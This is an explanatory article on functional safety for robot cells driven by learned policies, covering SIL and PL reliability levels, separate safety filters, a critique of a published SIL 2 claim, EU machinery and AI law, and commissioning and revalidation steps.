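How much revalidation a retrained policy needs depends mainly on whether the cell relies on that policy to protect the worker. If a separate system can stop the arm whatever the policy outputs, an approver can examine that system once and treat a new policy largely as a production change. Without such a system, the approver has to reassess the safety of the whole cell after every retraining.

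### Safety functions and their required reliability

**Functional safety** is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. Engineers divide it into **safety functions**. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. For example, stopping the arm before a person can reach it is a safety function, while picking a part without dropping it usually isn't.

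Two standards define levels of reliability for such a function. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, has safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. ISO 13849, which is specific to machinery, has performance levels (PL) from a to e. For functions needed often, each level in both standards sets a range for the average rate of dangerous failures. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act when needed, while a fault that only stops the arm unnecessarily counts as safe.

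| Dangerous failures per hour | ISO 13849 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | PL a | – |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | PL b | SIL 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | PL c | SIL 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | PL d | SIL 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | PL e | SIL 3 |

PL d therefore allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, or 114 years of continuous operation. IEC 61508 has a second scale for functions that a machine needs no more than once a year. This scale limits the probability that the function fails when needed, which for SIL 2 is between 0.001 and 0.01. The inverse of that probability is the **risk reduction factor**, here 100 to 1,000. A cobot may have to stop for a worker many times an hour, so the hourly scale applies to its stop function.

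Under ISO 13849, the required performance level (PL) depends on the severity of the possible injury, the worker's exposure and the chance of avoiding harm. If the gripper could permanently damage a finger and the worker reaches in all day, the safety function needs PL d when the worker can usually pull the hand away in time, and PL e otherwise. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 had one general requirement, PL d with a structure that tolerates a single fault. The 2025 edition is more explicit about individual functions and, for example, sets a default of PL d for the 250 mm/s reduced speed.

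Engineers check a safety function against PL d by adding up the failure rates of its parts, because demonstrating PL d by running the cell would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure. If the sensor contributes 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the safety controller 1 × 10⁻⁷ and the drives and brakes 2 × 10⁻⁷, the total of 7 × 10⁻⁷ is within PL d. Replacing that sensor with a camera that has a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ would lower the whole function to PL c. The standards also require a structure that detects or tolerates faults and a development process that prevents design errors.

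Thumm and colleagues' calibrated forecasts have a bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which takes up almost the entire PL d allowance before the camera hardware, computer and brakes add their own failures. For a worker who spends half of each hour in the arm's path, the bound scales to 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is only in the range of PL a.

### Why the policy usually stays outside

In the usual design, sensors detect the worker, a filter determines whether the arm may continue, and drives and brakes stop it if not. Together they perform the safety function, while the policy only outputs motion commands. Even Abbas and colleagues, who want to build the safety standards into training, write that safety-rated controllers, relays, emergency stops and scanners overcome the safety concerns about learned control in industry.

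A filter is easier to test than a learned policy because it has a specification. For a given distance, speed and stopping time, a test engineer can calculate whether the filter should stop the arm and compare that with what it does. A policy has no specification of correct outputs to compare against. Its errors also differ from the random failures covered by component data. A worn relay fails at an unpredictable moment, but a badly trained network makes the same mistake whenever the same situation occurs, in every cell that uses it.

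The division only works if the policy and the filter are separate. The policy's computer must not be able to change the filter's limits, and a crash on that computer must not delay a stop. The filter also needs suitable hardware. Thumm and Althoff timed their shield on a laptop, which is fine for research, but their proof covers the algorithm, not memory faults that corrupt its result. A safety-rated controller typically runs the calculation in two channels and stops the arm if the results differ.

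Porting a research shield to such a controller is a lot of work. An easier compromise is to run the shield on an ordinary computer for smooth motion and rely on a certified laser scanner and the arm's built-in speed monitoring for safety. An approver then counts only the certified parts as safety measures. The cell loses much of the shield's advantage, though, because the coarser certified system now determines how close the worker can come before the arm slows down.

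If the filter gets the worker's position from a neural network that finds hands in camera images, that network is part of the safety function, even if the policy is not. This is easy to overlook, and an error in the network can make even a perfect filter fail.

### The case for crediting the policy

A good policy can reduce some risks that remain even with a verified stop, such as the worker walking into the stationary arm or a sharp part coming to rest at head height.

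A weaker argument is that the filter's failures matter less if the policy needs the filter less often. In the invented comparison of penalty weights, a low penalty cut filter stops from 38 to 14 per hour. Suppose someone tests the filter once a day and it fails unnoticed between tests. At 38 stops an hour, the arm next needs the filter after 1.6 minutes on average, and at 14, after 4.3 minutes. Either way, the worker is exposed long before the next test. The argument would be strong only if the policy went days without needing the filter.

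Anyone who wants credit for the policy should therefore make a narrow claim, for example that the arm stops in a low, folded posture in at least nine out of ten stops. With independent trials, 29 successes in a row support that with 95% confidence. The evidence would also have to include:

- a frozen network and a written description of the conditions it may work in
- test scenarios that nobody used in training or tuning
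- a check that detects when conditions leave that description
- an analysis of failures that affect the policy and the filter together, such as a blocked camera that feeds both.

A ten-fold risk reduction is small compared with what a safety function provides. Similarly, under IEC 61508, a designer may not claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for a control system that was not developed as safety-related. That rate is at least ten times what PL d allows.

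### A SIL 2 claim for a learned policy

Abbas and colleagues made a much larger claim, assigning SIL 2 to both the policy trained with safety penalties and the one trained without them. To calculate this, they ran 500 simulated episodes with a raised work surface and an enlarged object, and added the data from their tests on the real arm. They divided the number of steps by the number of collisions and speed violations and called the result the mean time to failure (MTTF).

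| Measure | Simulated, plain | Simulated, penalised | Real, plain | Real, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTTF, in steps | 593.53 | 549.85 | 440.30 | 742.34 |
| Probability of failure on demand | 0.0017 | 0.0018 | 0.0023 | 0.0013 |
| Risk reduction factor | 593.53 | 549.85 | 440.30 | 742.34 |

Their printed formula for the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is

$$\text{PFD} \approx \Big(1 - \sum_{s} \pi(s)\Big)\,(1 - \text{MTTF}),$$

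where the sum is the probability that the system is in a safe state. They set it to zero. For an MTTF of 549.85, the formula then gives −548.85, which can't be a probability. The published values match 1/MTTF instead, so the risk reduction factor is simply the number of steps per violation under another name.

Setting the probability of a safe state to zero is cautious within the formula, because any larger value would reduce the PFD. But Abbas and colleagues justify the zero by saying that failures in their set-up are non-hazardous, which would suggest a value near one. And if the failures were harmless, counting them doesn't measure dangerous failures.

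The larger problem is that a violation rate per control step can't be compared directly with the limits in IEC 61508, which are set per hour, or per demand for functions that are rarely needed. At five steps a second, one violation every 742 steps is about 24 violations per hour. SIL 2 allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours, so this rate is about 24 million times too high.

Counting in steps also makes the result depend on the control rate. If the same arm made the same movements with ten times as many steps per second, its risk reduction factor would rise from 742 to 7,420, in the SIL 3 range, although the worker would be no safer.

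Treating each step as a demand doesn't help either, because most steps contain no hazard. If one step in a hundred required the policy to avoid a hazard, 742 steps would contain about seven demands and one failure. That is a failure probability of about 13%, which is too high even for SIL 1.

The real-arm figures are also hard to reconcile with the published violation counts. Over 39 runs, the penalised policy had 77 collisions and speed violations and the plain policy had 33. For the penalised policy to have the longer MTTF, its runs must have averaged almost 1,500 steps, about four times as many as the plain policy's. Abbas and colleagues don't explain this.

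The paper does report that a functional safety expert at Pilz, a maker of industrial safety equipment, reviewed the assessment, and that the final level took into account a risk assessment as well as the calculation. The expert may have considered protective equipment in the cell that the calculation omits, but then the SIL would describe that equipment rather than the policy. The paper doesn't include the risk assessment, so readers can't check this. IEC 61508 also requires assessors to be independent, more so at higher levels, and two of the paper's authors work at Pilz. The review can't convert violations per step into failures per hour, so an approver should not accept this result as evidence that a learned policy has reached SIL 2.

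### The law in the European Union

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces Directive 2006/42/EC. A joint industry paper, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), asked for more time because companies might interpret the new provisions differently. The July 2026 amendment to the regulation did not change the date. A factory that builds a cell for its own use counts as the manufacturer and has the same duties as a company that sells one.

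For most machinery, the manufacturer may carry out the conformity assessment without an outside body. Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions. Part A includes safety components that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour to perform a safety function, and machinery with such systems built in. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* confirms that an outside assessment is compulsory for these. If the system is built into a machine, the requirement covers only that system. Part B includes devices that detect people and logic units for safety functions. According to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), these need an outside assessment only if the manufacturer has not fully applied harmonised standards, which are standards the EU has officially recognised for this purpose.

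The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving" in either its list of definitions or its annex of safety requirements. The term clearly covers a network that keeps learning in the cell, but whether it covers one with fixed weights is disputed. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* argues that a fixed network may still qualify if its training enables it to respond flexibly to new inputs, though Intertek sells certification and so has an interest in a broad reading. Parts of the regulation suggest a narrower reading, since manufacturers must assess hazards that might arise later from the "intended evolution" of the behaviour. The Commission's guide might settle the question, but according to IBF Solutions it existed only as draft chapters.

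Part A covers only systems that ensure safety functions, so it does not apply to a policy outside the safety function. It may apply to a neural network that tracks the worker for the filter. The manufacturer of such a network should ask an assessment body for a written opinion before fixing the design, or use a conventional certified sensor for the safety function.

Some requirements affect the design whichever body assesses it. Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, which is hard to show for a policy without a filter. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. Machinery with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space. Its software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep these records for a year.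 At 250 checks a second and 200 bytes per check, the records take up about 1.4 GB per eight-hour shift, or 360 GB for 250 shifts.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added requirements for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, largely exempted machinery from these requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the EU recognises AI standards for machinery, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

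Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the resulting gap and says that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. That is fair for matters such as training data quality, but the rules on self-evolving behaviour and the general duty to prevent hazards from control errors will apply from January 2027.

The amendment also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which will determine who has to meet the new requirements. A component now fulfils a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The recitals exclude systems intended solely for automation or performance optimisation, a description that fits a picking policy. However, a component also qualifies if its failure endangers people. An effective filter stops the robot when the policy produces a bad output,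 but without one the policy could count as a safety component whatever its maker intended.

### The order of work

**Risk assessment** comes first because it determines which safety functions the cell needs and how reliable they must be. The Machinery Regulation requires designers to remove hazards before adding protective devices, so rounding the gripper's edges or choosing a lighter arm comes before tuning a filter. Assessors should assume the policy can command any motion the arm can make, since no one can list the network's outputs in advance.

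**Filter validation** follows from that assumption. The engineer replaces the policy with a program that sends the worst commands available, such as moving at full speed towards a dummy hand. They then unplug a camera, freeze its last image, overload the computer and kill the filter program. Each fault must stop the robot within the time assumed in the filter's design.

**Force measurement** is necessary wherever the design permits contact. In a conventional cell, an engineer can measure at the places where the programmed path might hit someone. A learned policy has no fixed path, so the measurements have to cover the limits of the filter. The engineer drives the arm into the measuring device at the highest energy the filter allows, in the least favourable posture and with the real tool attached, and measures both the first impact and any sustained pressure.

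**Sensor qualification** has to establish the sensor's error, its delay and the smallest body part it reliably detects. For cameras, tests should include gloves, dark sleeves, glare and partly hidden hands. IEC TS 61496-4-3, a technical specification for protective devices that detect people with stereo cameras, is a sensible starting point, but it deals with detecting someone in a defined zone. A network that estimates the position of every joint needs further evidence about its errors, including how often it reports a plausible position for a hand it can't see.

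**Transfer from simulation** is the next step, and the engineer needs to set acceptance limits for it beforehand. Stopping distances, tracking errors and filter interventions on the real arm should be close to the simulated values. In Abbas and colleagues' experiments, speed violations jumped on the real arm, so the controller would have failed such a check before anyone came within reach.

The cell can then go into operation in stages.

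| Stage | Who is within reach | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced speed | Nobody | Stopping times and tracking errors stay within the filter's assumptions |
| Full speed | Dummy hand on a rail | The filter acts correctly in every hazard scenario |
| Supervised work | One trained person, with a colleague at the emergency stop | Interventions are about as frequent as in simulation |
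| Limited production | Regular workers on one shift | Measured hand speeds and sensor delays stay within their bounds |

Workers on the first production shift should also say whether the arm startles them. The Machinery Regulation includes psychological stress from working with machinery among the risks to prevent, and a learned policy could cause such stress by swinging the arm past someone's face, even at a legal distance.

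### What to repeat after a change

With a separate safety function, a change requires new tests only of the things it affects.

| Change | Work to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained policy, same filter | Hazard scenarios, resting postures, supervised work, throughput |
| New tool or sharper part | Energy limits, robot shape and mass, stopping times, force measurements |
| Moved table or new fixture | Clamping model, camera views, force measurements at new trapping points |
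| New camera or retrained tracking network | Sensor qualification, then filter validation |
| New filter software or settings | Filter validation, then the policy's hazard scenarios |

A new tool can therefore need more safety work than a new policy. It also changes the policy's task, so the engineer may have to retrain the policy and repeat the work in the first row too.

The Machinery Regulation calls a more serious change a **substantial modification** if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires new protective devices or measures for stability or strength. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. A manufacturer who expects to retrain the policy should therefore describe the retraining in the original documentation, along with the filter limits that every new version must respect and the tests it must pass.

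The records have to show which software version was running. The regulation requires machinery to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to collect evidence of changes to that software. Manufacturers must also keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. The engineer can store a digital fingerprint of the approved policy network and set the controller not to start if the loaded file doesn't match. This prevents an untested network from running in the cell.
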